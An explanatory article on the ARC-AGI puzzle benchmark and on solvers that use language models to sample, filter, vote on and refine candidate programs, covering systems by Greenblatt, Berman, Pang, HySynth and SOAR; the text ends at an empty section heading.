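# Language-model program search on ARC-AGI puzzles and what its scores show

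## ARC-AGI puzzles and the idea of solving them by finding a program

ARC-AGI, short for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle sets that test whether a person or a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids next to the grids they turn into, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without training. Computer programs solved only a minority of the puzzles until 2024, long after they had overtaken people at chess and Go.

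A solver can treat the hidden change in a puzzle as a short computer program and search for it. The solver writes many possible programs, runs each on the worked examples, and keeps the ones that produce the correct outputs. Researchers first built these programs from small, hand-made sets of operations. Around 2023 they began using large language models, which can produce a lot of working code, to write the programs. Scores have since risen steeply, and people disagree about what the rise shows.

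### The format of a task

A single puzzle is called a *task*. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2024*, their report on that year's competition. A task has two or more *demonstration pairs* (the median is three), each with an input grid and its correct output grid, followed by one or more test inputs without their outputs. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 rows by 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people usually view as colours. The solver gets two attempts at each test input. The original rules gave three, to allow for slight ambiguity in a task and mistakes in filling in the grid.

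The solver has to decide the output grid's height and width as well as its contents. An answer counts only if its shape and every cell match the correct output, so a grid with 899 of 900 cells right gets no credit. Guessing is hopeless because there are 10^900 ways to fill a grid of the largest size.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a complete, very simple sample task that uses only 2×2 grids. In the table, a slash separates the upper row from the lower one, and 0 is the background.

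| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Most readers will quickly see that the rule is to fill the whole grid with the colour of its one coloured cell. For the test input, this correctly gives a grid of 8s. But a second rule, "fill the grid with the larger number in the left column", also fits all three demonstrations, because the coloured cell is in the left column in each. In the test input the 8 is on the right, so the second rule gives a grid of zeros. A solver that cannot choose between the two rules could use one attempt on each and still get the task right.

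Tasks in the actual test sets are harder than this. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second version of the benchmark with task 898e7135, in which the input is a large grid containing a rectangular frame. The framed area has holes of various shapes, and coloured objects are scattered around the grid. The solver has to crop the grid to the frame, rescale each object, and fit it into the hole of the same shape. Each step is easy to describe, but it is hard to find all of them from a handful of pairs and to see how they depend on one another.

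The tasks require no language or schooling. They assume only what developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, a small set of expectations and abilities that people are born with or acquire very early, typically before the age of four. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) lists four kinds. People expect objects to hold together, persist and affect each other by contact. In one task, for example, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. People also expect some things to pursue goals. They can count, add and compare small numbers (the quantities in the tasks stay below about ten). They understand elementary geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside. A task shouldn't include an arrow, because people have to learn what arrows mean. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled exactly which knowledge is innate, and that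 the tasks may not capture it well.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 tasks. The 800 public tasks consist of 400 easier training tasks, which introduce the format and the core knowledge, and 400 harder evaluation tasks, which researchers can use to measure their own progress. The other 200 are unpublished and split into two sets of 100.

Scores on the *private set* decide the competitions. Entrants submit their software, and the organisers run it on a machine with no internet connection. Outsiders can reach commercial models only over the internet, so in 2024 the organisers added the *semi-private set* to test them. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the tests, requires each company to agree to retain none of the data. It calls the set only "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some data may still leak over time.

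Tasks are hidden because developers who can read them can also solve them and write the answers into the program. The score then reflects the developers' intelligence, which is an old weakness of intelligence tests for machines. Chollet therefore wanted to measure what he calls developer-aware generalisation, which means success on problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

Keeping test tasks hidden only partly protects the benchmark. Every major competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the tasks. A larger worry is that a company can train a model on enormous numbers of similar tasks without seeing the hidden ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, think this has happened, whether deliberately or not.

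### How well people do

Human scores vary a good deal depending on who took the test and how it was scored. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

Ordinary test-takers do less well. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 946 online workers for the 400 public evaluation tasks and gave each person five. About ten people worked on each task, with three attempts each, and they learned after each attempt whether it was right. On average they solved 48% of tasks on the first attempt, 60% within two attempts, the number machines now get, and 64% within three. A quarter of the participants dropped out before finishing. Counting their unfinished tasks as failures lowers the 64% average to 56%, and counting them as solved raises it to 69%.

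Yet for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten or so workers found the solution. This figure and the 64% come from the same answers, but the 64% describes a typical person, while the 99% describes a group that gets credit whenever any member succeeds. The equivalent of the group figure for a machine's output is called *coverage*, the share of tasks for which at least one of a given number of candidates is correct. Coverage can rise but not fall as candidates are added. The claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2 is also about a group. At least two people solved each task in its evaluation sets, but Chollet and colleagues report that individuals succeeded on 66% of the test grids they attempted. Whether a machine has reached "human level" therefore depends heavily on which human figure it is compared with.

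### Skill and intelligence

Chollet made the puzzles to accompany an argument about what AI researchers should measure. He thought the field had mostly measured *skill*, meaning how well a system performs a particular task, and that a machine's skill is weak evidence of its intelligence. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it, and so must be good at learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without learning the game this way, because its builders had supplied what it needed. Neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it was useful for much besides similar board games.

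Chollet argues that a developer can produce skill without intelligence either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. His example of the second is a table that stores past situations with the right response to each and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough examples, the table could master any video game for which someone can generate unlimited data, but those examples would not help it play a different game.

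He defines *intelligence* instead as efficiency in acquiring skill. Of two systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up with more skill. The formal version averages over a range of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters, and each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

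Chollet measures the last three quantities by program length, starting from the shortest program that solves the task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction of that program which the system already contains, in effect, before it starts. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system takes in during practice, measured on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the program that would still be missing given both the untrained system and a second program, the shortest one that performs perfectly on the practice examples. If the second program also does well enough on the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task contributes nothing however well the system does.

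Nobody can calculate such shortest lengths in general, and Chollet grants that ARC does not quantify generalisation difficulty. An ARC-AGI score is the percentage of tasks solved. In his terms, it measures skill, and it can serve as a proxy for intelligence only as long as the test keeps priors and experience small. The test is restricted to core knowledge to limit priors, and it gives few demonstration pairs to limit experience. The hidden sets are meant to stop developers from adding more of either. The formula does not include computing effort, though Chollet lists it among several optional additions.

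### A task as a search for a program

Every task has a rule that turns input grids into output grids, and a computer program can express any such rule precisely. The demonstration pairs then serve as a specification, since they show what the program must produce for certain inputs. Finding a program that meets a specification is called program synthesis. Computer scientists had worked on it for decades when Chollet's 2019 paper recommended treating ARC as a program synthesis problem. The makers of ARC-AGI-2 also compared tasks in terms of programs, treating two tasks as duplicates if one program would probably solve both.

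A *candidate program* is a proposed rule, written in code or plain language. A solver's *hypothesis space* is the set of all candidates it could in principle propose. The programming language a solver uses determines the extent of that space, so early entrants designed their own *domain-specific languages* (DSLs), which are small programming languages for one kind of problem. A DSL for ARC might have operations that rotate or mirror a grid, pick out the largest object, or fill an area with a colour. With suitable operations, the rule of the sample task takes two steps: find the colour that is not background, then fill the grid with it.

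Chollet suggested that a solver could use a DSL to generate programs that reproduce the demonstration outputs, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and run the best three on the test input, one for each attempt then allowed. One way to generate the programs is *blind enumeration*, in which the solver tries the programs of the language in a fixed order, without a learned estimate of which are likely. This was enough to win the first public competition, in 2020. But the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. If a DSL has 100 operations that each turn one grid into another, there are 10,000 two-step programs and ten billion five-step programs. A task like 898e7135, which involves cropping, rescaling and matching, needs a long program in most such languages.

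However it generates candidate programs, the solver runs each one on the demonstration inputs and discards any that don't reproduce every output. This step is the *filter*. A wrong program that passes the filter is a *false positive*. For example, the left-column rule for the sample task reproduces all three demonstrations but fails on the test input. Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to be reliably the right one, so a solver may need another way to choose among the programs that pass.

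Finding a program and then running it is called *induction*. A solver can also predict the output grid directly from the demonstrations and the test input, without a program, which is called *transduction*. Chollet and colleagues note that the two approaches tend to solve different tasks, and that the best entries of 2024 combined them. An important practical advantage of induction is that a solver can check any number of programs against the demonstration pairs, whose correct outputs are known, without using up an attempt.

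ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grid format of ARC-AGI-1, but its tasks combine several interacting rules. Its makers chose them to resist brute-force search. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed examples with interactive, turn-based environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover even the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

In the two grid versions, the limit of two attempts applies only to submitted answers, so a solver with enough computing power may try thousands or millions of programs before it submits anything. ARC Prize accepts that brute-force search could eventually solve ARC-AGI, given unlimited time and resources, but holds that this would not be true intelligence. A language model that writes a few thousand programs for a task is harder to judge, because its search is limited and draws on what it learned in training. A high score from that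 kind of search could show adaptation to something new, or only that the solver tried enough candidates.

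## Sampling programs from a language model and filtering them

A language model can replace the blind enumeration that early entrants used. The solver samples many programs from the model and checks their results with a Python interpreter, instead of stepping through the programs of a hand-made DSL. The model needs no special training on ARC tasks, and nobody has to guess in advance which operations the hidden tasks will require.

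### From grids to two answers

The solver starts by writing the grids as text, usually with one digit per cell and one line per row. This makes a puzzle harder than it looks on a screen. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 digits apart, so a shape that a person sees at a glance is split into separate runs of digits. *ConceptSearch* (Singhal and Shroff, 2025) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues in which GPT models did better on ARC-like tasks laid out along a single line than on two-dimensional ones. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to the models' trouble keeping objects together across a grid.

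The prompt contains the demonstration pairs, often the test input, and a request for a Python function that turns an input grid into its output. It can also include an instruction to reason first. Singhal and Shroff describe Hypothesis Search, a 2024 method in which the model states the rule in plain words before translating it into code. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, found that it worked significantly better than direct prompting. A sentence like "fill each box with the colour of its corner" leaves out the loops and indexes that can distract a model from the idea. The code is still needed because sentences are ambiguous and a computer can't run them.

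The solver sends the same prompt k times, where k is the sample budget. Language models pick each word partly at random, so the replies vary, but they can still repeat. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) drew ten programs for one task from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and six were identical. A large budget helps most with tasks the model usually gets wrong but occasionally gets right. If the correct program turns up once in 500 draws on average, it has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000.

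An interpreter then runs each function on the demonstration inputs, and the solver discards any function that crashes, never finishes or gets even one output cell wrong. Some solvers instead send functions that are nearly right back to the model for repair. Nearly all the compute goes to generating the functions with the model.

Several functions may pass the filter but produce different grids for the test input, so the solver takes a vote. It runs each of these functions on the test input, groups the ones that produce the same grid, and submits the grids from the two largest groups. It groups them by output because two functions with quite different code can carry out the same rule.

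*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) gives a simple reason to trust such votes. A solution can go wrong in many ways, but only one grid is right, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct answers match. The paper applies this to directly predicted grids and compares it with AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, which sorted its programs into clusters and treated the largest as the most likely to be correct. The argument holds only if the model is reasonably competent, because a mistake it repeats often enough will win the vote.

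Some solvers also count votes from programs that fail some of the demonstration pairs. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, weight each program's vote by the share of pairs it gets right, so a program that reproduces two pairs out of three has a weight of two thirds. The solver can then submit an answer even when no program passes the filter, which happens often on hard tasks.

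### Why the model writes code

The same model could write the test output directly. It could produce 2,000 output grids for a task as easily as 2,000 programs, but the solver would have nothing to check them against. Asking the model to predict the demonstration outputs too would be a weak check, because they are in the prompt and the model could copy them.

A function is harder to fake because the same few lines must turn every demonstration input into its output and then produce an output for the test input. A function that merely stored the demonstration outputs would pass the filter but have no answer for the test. The filter cannot remove subtler false positives, but it eliminates a great many wrong ideas with almost no computation.

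Code also separates finding the rule from carrying it out. A model that writes a 900-cell grid digit by digit can get any cell wrong, even if it has found the right rule. If it were 99.9% accurate on each cell and its errors were independent, it would complete the grid without a mistake only 41% of the time. A Python interpreter executes a correct function exactly, whatever the size of the grid. A person can also read the function to see what rule the model proposed.

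Earlier solvers relied on purpose-built DSLs. One reason to use Python instead is that language models have seen an enormous amount of it and none of a newly invented language. Barke and colleagues measured how much this familiarity helps. When they asked GPT-4o for programs that used TensorFlow, a popular Python library, 99.9% of the replies were grammatically valid. When they asked for programs in their DSL for ARC, 78.4% were valid, even though the prompt included the DSL's grammar.

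Python can also express any rule an ARC task might contain, whereas a DSL can leave one out by accident. But this makes the space of possible programs far too large to enumerate blindly, so the method depends on the model writing plausible programs much more often than chance would.

### An invented puzzle with five candidate programs

The puzzle below is a made-up example and does not come from any ARC set. As before, slashes separate rows and 0 is the background.

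| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 0 / 0 2 0 / 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 / 0 2 0 / 0 0 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 5 0 0 / 5 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 0 0 5 / 0 5 5 / 0 0 5 |
| Test | 7 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 7 7 0 | ? |

Suppose that k is 5 and that the model writes the following programs, described here in words.

| Candidate program | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Output for the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
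| A. Mirror the grid from left to right | right | right | 0 0 7 / 0 0 0 / 0 7 7 |
| B. Swap the left and right columns | right | right | 0 0 7 / 0 0 0 / 0 7 7 |
| C. Rotate the grid by half a turn | right | right | 0 7 7 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 7 |
| D. Move every 1 to the right-hand column | right | wrong | 7 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 7 7 0 |
| E. Turn the grid upside down | wrong | wrong | 7 7 0 / 0 0 0 / 7 0 0 |

The filter removes programs D and E. Program E turns the grid upside down, which changes neither demonstration input because each has matching top and bottom rows. Program D solves the first pair but leaves the second input unchanged because it contains no 1s.

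Programs A, B and C pass the filter. A and B have different code, but they do the same thing to any grid three cells wide, so both produce the same mirrored grid for the test input, and it gets two votes. C's rotated grid gets one. The solver submits the mirrored grid as its first answer and the rotated grid as its second. Under the weighting that Pourcel and colleagues use, D would also have half a vote and E none, and the solver would submit the same two grids.

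The matching top and bottom rows also explain why C passed the filter. On such inputs, a half turn and a left-to-right mirroring have the same effect, so the two programs' outputs differ only on the test input. Their Python code is nearly identical too. A is `[row[::-1] for row in grid]`, and C adds another `[::-1]` after `grid`.

The demonstrations give no reason to prefer A to C. The mirrored grid wins because the model wrote mirroring programs more often, so the vote reflects the model's bias toward some rules. That bias may well be a good guide, since people who design puzzles also favour some rules over others. If the designer intended a half turn, the second attempt would still solve the task.

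### Greenblatt's GPT-4o system

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried the method on a large scale in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he had GPT-4o generate 2,048 programs per task and checked them against the demonstrations. That is about 205,000 programs for a set of 100 tasks.

Chollet and colleagues report that the system scored 43% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 42% on the public evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize prompted GPT-4o directly, the model scored only 5% and 9%. The software around the model raised the semi-private score more than eightfold without any change to the model, so a single figure for "GPT-4o on ARC" would mean little.

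It is less clear how much of the gain came from sampling and filtering alone. ARC Prize tested every model with the same plain prompt and no optimisations, because it wanted to measure the bare model. Greenblatt changed the prompt, the form of the answer and the number of tries together, and also had the model repair some of its failed programs. But scores rose steadily as he increased k, which suggests that the number of samples mattered a good deal.

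The nearly equal scores on public and unpublished tasks are weak evidence that GPT-4o did not simply remember solutions to the public tasks, which would probably have raised its public score. But with only 100 semi-private tasks, chance alone can easily move the result by five points in either direction, so the comparison would miss a modest effect of memorization.

At the time, search raised scores more than a newer model did. In September 2024, ARC Prize tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model, with its standard prompt. The model scored 18% on the semi-private set, less than half of Greenblatt's score with search and an older model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%.

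Pourcel and colleagues later found a similar jump with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Without search, these models solved 1–2% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. With 6,000 candidate programs per task, half of them new and half revisions of earlier ones, they solved 14–26%, depending on the model. Two commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 8% and about 21% without search. A weaker model that samples many programs can therefore outscore a stronger one used without search, at least on tasks of this kind.

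### Letting the model's samples steer an enumeration

Filtering discards most of the programs the model writes. If none passes, a solver that only samples and filters has used up its samples and gained no information about the task, even if many of the failed programs contain the right components. HySynth, built by Barke and colleagues, uses those components. It returns to enumerating the programs of a DSL, but orders them based on the model's attempts.

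Their running example is a task in which every grey object takes on the colour of a single-cell neighbour. None of the ten programs they drew from GPT-4o was correct, but the most common one lacked only the condition that the neighbour be a single cell. Nearly all ten used the operations the solution needs, such as recolouring an object and checking whether two objects are neighbours, and none used irrelevant ones such as moving or rotating. When the team raised the number of samples to 125, it got exactly one correct program.

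HySynth turns this pattern into numbers. A formal grammar defines the DSL by listing the alternatives available at each point in a program. For instance, a step that changes an object might recolour it, move it or rotate it. The system asks GPT-4o for 100 programs, counts how often each alternative occurs, and estimates its probability as

(times used + 1) ÷ (total uses of all the alternatives + number of alternatives).

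The added 1 gives a small probability to any alternative the model never used. Suppose a grammar offers four ways to change an object, and ten sampled programs all recolour it. Recolouring then gets a probability of 11/14, and each of the others gets 1/14.

Next, the system converts each step's probability into a weight by taking the negative logarithm, so likelier steps have lower weights. In this example, recolouring has a weight of 0.24 and each of the other steps has a weight of 2.64, which the search rounds up to 1 and 3. A program's weight is the sum of its steps' weights. The search builds every program of weight 1, then every program of weight 2, and so on, making larger programs from smaller ones it has already built. If two programs have the same effect on all the demonstration inputs, it keeps only one. It stops when a program reproduces every demonstration output.

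Because the language model writes its samples before the enumeration begins, the search can go through hundreds of thousands of programs without calling the model again. Sampling took about 12 seconds per ARC task. On the task with the grey objects, a search that weighted every step equally needed about 450,000 programs and 4.5 minutes. With weights learned from GPT-4o, it needed about 220,000 programs and one minute.

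Barke and colleagues tested HySynth on 160 ARC tasks that centre on objects, which suit its DSL, and allowed ten minutes for each. HySynth solved 58. ARGA, an earlier solver whose DSL they had adapted, solved 51 on the same hardware, although its developers had reported 57. The language model does not explain the whole lead, since the team's search program beat ARGA even without the model's guidance. GPT-4o's samples alone solved at most 14 tasks. Because the 160 tasks were a selected group, HySynth's 36% is not comparable with Greenblatt's 43%.

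Two of the team's variations are more informative than the headline score. In one, the search gave equal probability to every component that appeared in the model's samples and excluded the rest. This did worse than unguided search on ARC, because the samples sometimes lacked a component that the solution needed. GPT-4o's suggestions were useful for deciding what to try first, but unreliable for ruling components out. In the other variation, HySynth solved almost as many ARC tasks with as few as ten programs from the model as with 100, and the best and worst versions differed by two tasks.

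HySynth still needs someone to design a DSL, which Barke and colleagues call arguably the biggest challenge in attacking ARC this way. Bad suggestions from the language model can also make the search slower than it would be without any. HySynth uses a general-purpose model with no extra training, but a solver can instead train its own network to guide the search, as Ouellette (2024) did in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*. His network has 452 million parameters and was first trained on about five million generated examples. It assigns probabilities to the operations at each position in a program, and the solver tries whole programs in order of their combined probability. Ouellette presents the system as a proof of concept and says it was not yet competitive on ARC.

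### What program search misses

All of these methods are inductive. Transduction, which predicts the output grid directly, produces no program to filter but solves some tasks that the inductive methods miss. Chollet and colleagues trace its first successes on ARC to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman in late 2023. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*.

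Li and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design on the same puzzles, one to write a program and the other to write the output grid. Comparing two existing solvers would have revealed little about the cause of any difference in their results, because different teams use different models and training data. To make the puzzles, the team started with Python programs that solve ARC training tasks and had a language model write new programs based on them, as Nguyen and Trinh describe in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). These programs generated new puzzles with known rules.

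The networks still succeeded on different tasks. The program writer was better at precise calculation and at rules that combine several concepts, while the grid predictor was better at rules that depend on fuzzier, perceptual judgements. For example, when a task requires removing stray cells from a damaged picture, most people can see which cells do not belong, but it is hard to write a definition of "stray" that works for every picture. Code is better suited to counting the objects in a grid and drawing a bar of that length, because the program is short and a model that predicts the grid directly can easily make the bar one cell too long.

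Li and colleagues found that a combination of program sampling and direct prediction of the output grid approached human performance on ARC. A solver can use the filter to combine the two, submitting a program's output if some program fits all the demonstrations and a predicted grid otherwise. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best entries on the 2024 leaderboards that used only one of the approaches scored around 40%, too low to compete with entries that combined them.

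Solvers that predict grids also have a partial substitute for the filter. The method in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* rotates or mirrors the whole task, has the model predict the output, and then undoes the change on the predicted grid. It repeats this for several orientations and takes a vote among the resulting grids. A model that has learned the rule should give the same answer in every orientation. This agreement is weaker evidence than a fit to known outputs, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

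By late 2026 a single model could do both jobs on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Nguyen and Trinh used Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, within the competition's limit of twelve hours on four graphics processors. The model reasons at length, writes an output grid, and then writes a Python program, which the harness tests on the demonstration pairs. A program that passes can supply the second of the two permitted answers, and Nguyen and Trinh found these answers were usually right. The model writes one program after each answer, whereas GPT-4o had needed thousands per task.

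The model's semi-private score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. The checked programs account for only part of the rise, because Nguyen and Trinh also trained the model on its own successful reasoning and managed its limited time better. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the original model without the twelve-hour limit, so the changes mostly recovered the points lost to the time limit. Nguyen and Trinh's best score, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, using a tool that checks programs.

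## Search that learns from its failed programs

A *refinement loop* uses the failed programs that plain sampling and filtering throw away. The solver scores each one, shows the model the code and the outputs it got wrong, and asks for a revision. It then scores the revision and repeats the process until a program passes the filter or the budget runs out. Chollet and colleagues call the spread of these loops the defining theme of ARC research in 2025.

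### What a revision adds, and how to score a failure

Revising a failed program can take fewer programs than starting again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule has two parts, and a model gets the first part right in one program out of 20 and the second in one out of ten, independently. Programs written from scratch then get both parts right about once in 200 draws. A solver that revises its programs needs about 20 draws to get the first part right and about ten revisions to get the second, provided the revisions leave the first part alone. The total is about 30 programs instead of 200, because the attempts needed for each part are added rather than multiplied.

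Learning from failed programs saves work only if the solver can recognise the ones that are partly right. These programs fail the filter, so the solver needs a partial score, and the obvious one is the share of output cells that match. This score works badly when the rule changes few cells. If a task recolours eight cells of a 20×20 grid, a program that returns the input unchanged matches 98% of the cells. A program that recolours the right cells but shifts the whole picture by one column may score much lower, although it needs only one small repair.

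Singhal and Shroff compared this score with two alternatives in ConceptSearch. Their solver gives Gemini 1.5 Pro two earlier programs with their outputs and scores, and the model writes five new ones, up to 500 per task. One version counts mismatched cells. Another uses a small image network, trained on puzzles sorted by concept, to measure how closely the change a program makes resembles the change in the demonstrations. In the third, a language model describes what the task seems to require and what each program does, and the solver measures how close the descriptions are in meaning.

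The search solved 25 of 50 tasks when guided by counting cells, even though that score can mislead. It also solved 25 with the image network and 29 with the verbal descriptions. On tasks that both methods solved, the two concept-based scores made the search 25–29% more efficient than counting cells did, measured in rounds of program writing. The four-task lead is small, and all 50 tasks came from the easier training set.

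*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes a simpler correction. Its solver still counts matching cells, but it rescales the count so that copying the input earns 0.2 and a perfect output earns 1. The rescaled count makes up 90% of a program's score. Another 7% comes from a reasoning model's judgement of whether the program suits the test inputs, which the solver can see without their outputs. In task 1ae2feb7, for example, every demonstration has a red dividing line, but one test input has a yellow line and another a green one, so a program that looks for red will fail. The last 3% rewards short code with few fixed numbers and colours.

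### Berman's evolved functions and instructions

In December 2024 Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, took the lead on ARC-AGI-1's public leaderboard with a loop modelled on biological evolution. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024) describes the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes up to 500 Python functions for a task over four generations, starting with 250 in the first. If none of these reproduces every demonstration output, the solver ranks them by the number of outputs they get entirely right and breaks ties by the number of correct cells. Claude then writes ten revisions of each of the ten best functions. In each of the next two generations, it writes five revisions of each of the five best.

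Ranking can eliminate a useful idea. Suppose 30 functions solve the first two demonstration pairs and one other function solves only the third. A solver that keeps only the top ten will lose that function, which may contain the missing part of the rule. Berman therefore ran a second track in which one prompt pools several functions, including some that do well on each pair, and the model combines them. Pooled prompts are longer and cost more, and models tend to use long prompts less effectively, so he kept both tracks.

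ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) confirmed a score of 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for the same model with a plain prompt. The ten-point lead over Greenblatt's GPT-4o system comes from changes in both model and method.

Berman tested the value of revision more directly on 60 training tasks, with 200 model calls per task. One generation of 200 functions solved 42 tasks, and four generations of 50 solved 45. Chance could easily produce a difference of three tasks. In the four-generation run, 19 of the 45 solutions came from revisions, but plain sampling must also have been able to solve many of those tasks, since it solved nearly as many in total. Revision helped most on tasks where the single generation had produced functions whose outputs were wrong in only one or two cells.

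In 2025, Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* kept the evolutionary design but replaced the Python functions with instructions in plain English. Berman had found that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often depend on context and visual judgement, and that code for them became long and brittle. Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, writes 30 instructions for each task. Further calls to Grok-4, rather than an interpreter, apply each instruction to the demonstration inputs as if their outputs were unknown, and the solver scores the resulting grids. If no instruction gets every pair right, the model revises each of the best five. If that fails too, it writes five more from a prompt that combines the best five so far.

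With at most 40 candidates per task, this system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 a task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Writing the instructions in English makes the filter less reliable, because Grok-4 may carry out a correct instruction wrongly, or follow a vague one correctly by guessing what it means. Imbue also tried evolving rules in plain language alone and saw no significant gain, at a much higher cost. Its solver prompts the model for a description first and then for code.

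### Pang's growing library

Berman's solvers start every task from scratch. If two tasks both require objects to fall until they hit something, the model has to work out the falling twice. Eric Pang built a solver that keeps its programs to reuse on later tasks. His write-up, *arc_agi*, cites DreamCoder, a 2020 system that alternates between solving tasks and extracting the common parts of its solutions, which it adds to its programming language. Pang's simpler version stores whole Python programs and uses a language model to select what to reuse from them.

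To fill the library, Pang ran Grok-4 once on each of the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, which yielded 538 programs; some calls timed out or returned invalid code. For each new task, the solver runs every program in the library on the demonstration inputs and scores the results. It then picks two programs at random, favoring those with better scores, and puts them in the prompt along with the differences between their outputs and the correct ones. The model writes five programs, and the solver adds the best one to the library even if it fails. After going through all the tasks, the solver makes a second pass with the enlarged library.

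Pang's system makes ten model calls per task, compared with up to 500 for Berman's first system. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 a task, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of that efficiency comes from the newer model. Grok-4 alone scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, so Pang's library and Berman's English instructions each added 10 to 13 points. The scores don't show how much of Pang's gain came from the stored programs and how much from ten tries with feedback.

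### SOAR and training on failures

In all of the systems above, the language model stays the same however many programs it writes. SOAR, built by Pourcel and colleagues, instead alternates between searching and retraining the model on what the search produced. The team also compared plain sampling with refinement, using the same number of programs for each, on all 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a comparison Berman could not afford. The table's second column of scores is for 3,000 new programs followed by 3,000 revisions, and the third is for the same search after SOAR's training.

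| Model | 6,000 new programs | 3,000 new, 3,000 revised | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 5.63% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 12.63% | 19.87% | 42.75% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 12.88% | 25.25% | 44.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 18.50% | 25.62% | 44.88% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 19.75% | 26.25% | 45.50% |

Refinement scored between 6.5 and 12.4 points higher than sampling with every model. With refinement, the 32B model (32 billion parameters) outscored plain sampling from Mistral-Large-2, which is almost four times as large. These results are better evidence for refinement than Berman's results on 60 tasks, though the two methods had equal budgets only in the number of programs. Revision prompts take more computation to process because they also contain the old program and its outputs.

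When choosing which programs to revise, SOAR favours those that get more of the demonstration pairs right, with a bonus for those it has explored less. The 7B model's score still stopped rising after about 5,200 programs, and increasing model size beyond 32 billion parameters helped little.

The retraining uses the fact that a wrong program is still the right answer to some other puzzle. In the previous section's invented puzzle, program E wrongly turned the grid upside down. Replacing the puzzle's original outputs with E's outputs makes a new puzzle that E solves. This relabelling turns every program that runs into a training example. The 400 training tasks produced 2.4 million examples, and SOAR kept up to 50 per task, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate. It also trained the model to revise programs, using cases in which a revision had corrected a wrong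 program.

The failed programs improved the score less than the correct ones did. Before any retraining, the 14B model solved 29.3% of the training tasks with 3,000 samples. Training only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%, and the relabelled mixture raised it to 36.5%. Two other ways of choosing relabelled programs did slightly worse than using the correct ones alone. All these scores are for the same tasks that supplied the training examples.

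After four rounds on the training tasks, Pourcel and colleagues ran two more on the evaluation tasks, using the demonstration pairs but not the test answers. These two rounds added 3–5 points. Extra computation does not explain the overall gain from training, since an untrained model with a budget of 12,600 programs, set to match the computation used in one round of SOAR, still did far worse.

SOAR's best-known result, solving 52% of the public evaluation tasks, comes from pooling 30,000 programs per task from all five models and taking a vote. No single model exceeded 45.5%. The pool contained a correct program for 57.25% of the tasks, so the vote failed to select a correct program for about one task in 20.

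### Harnesses around commercial models

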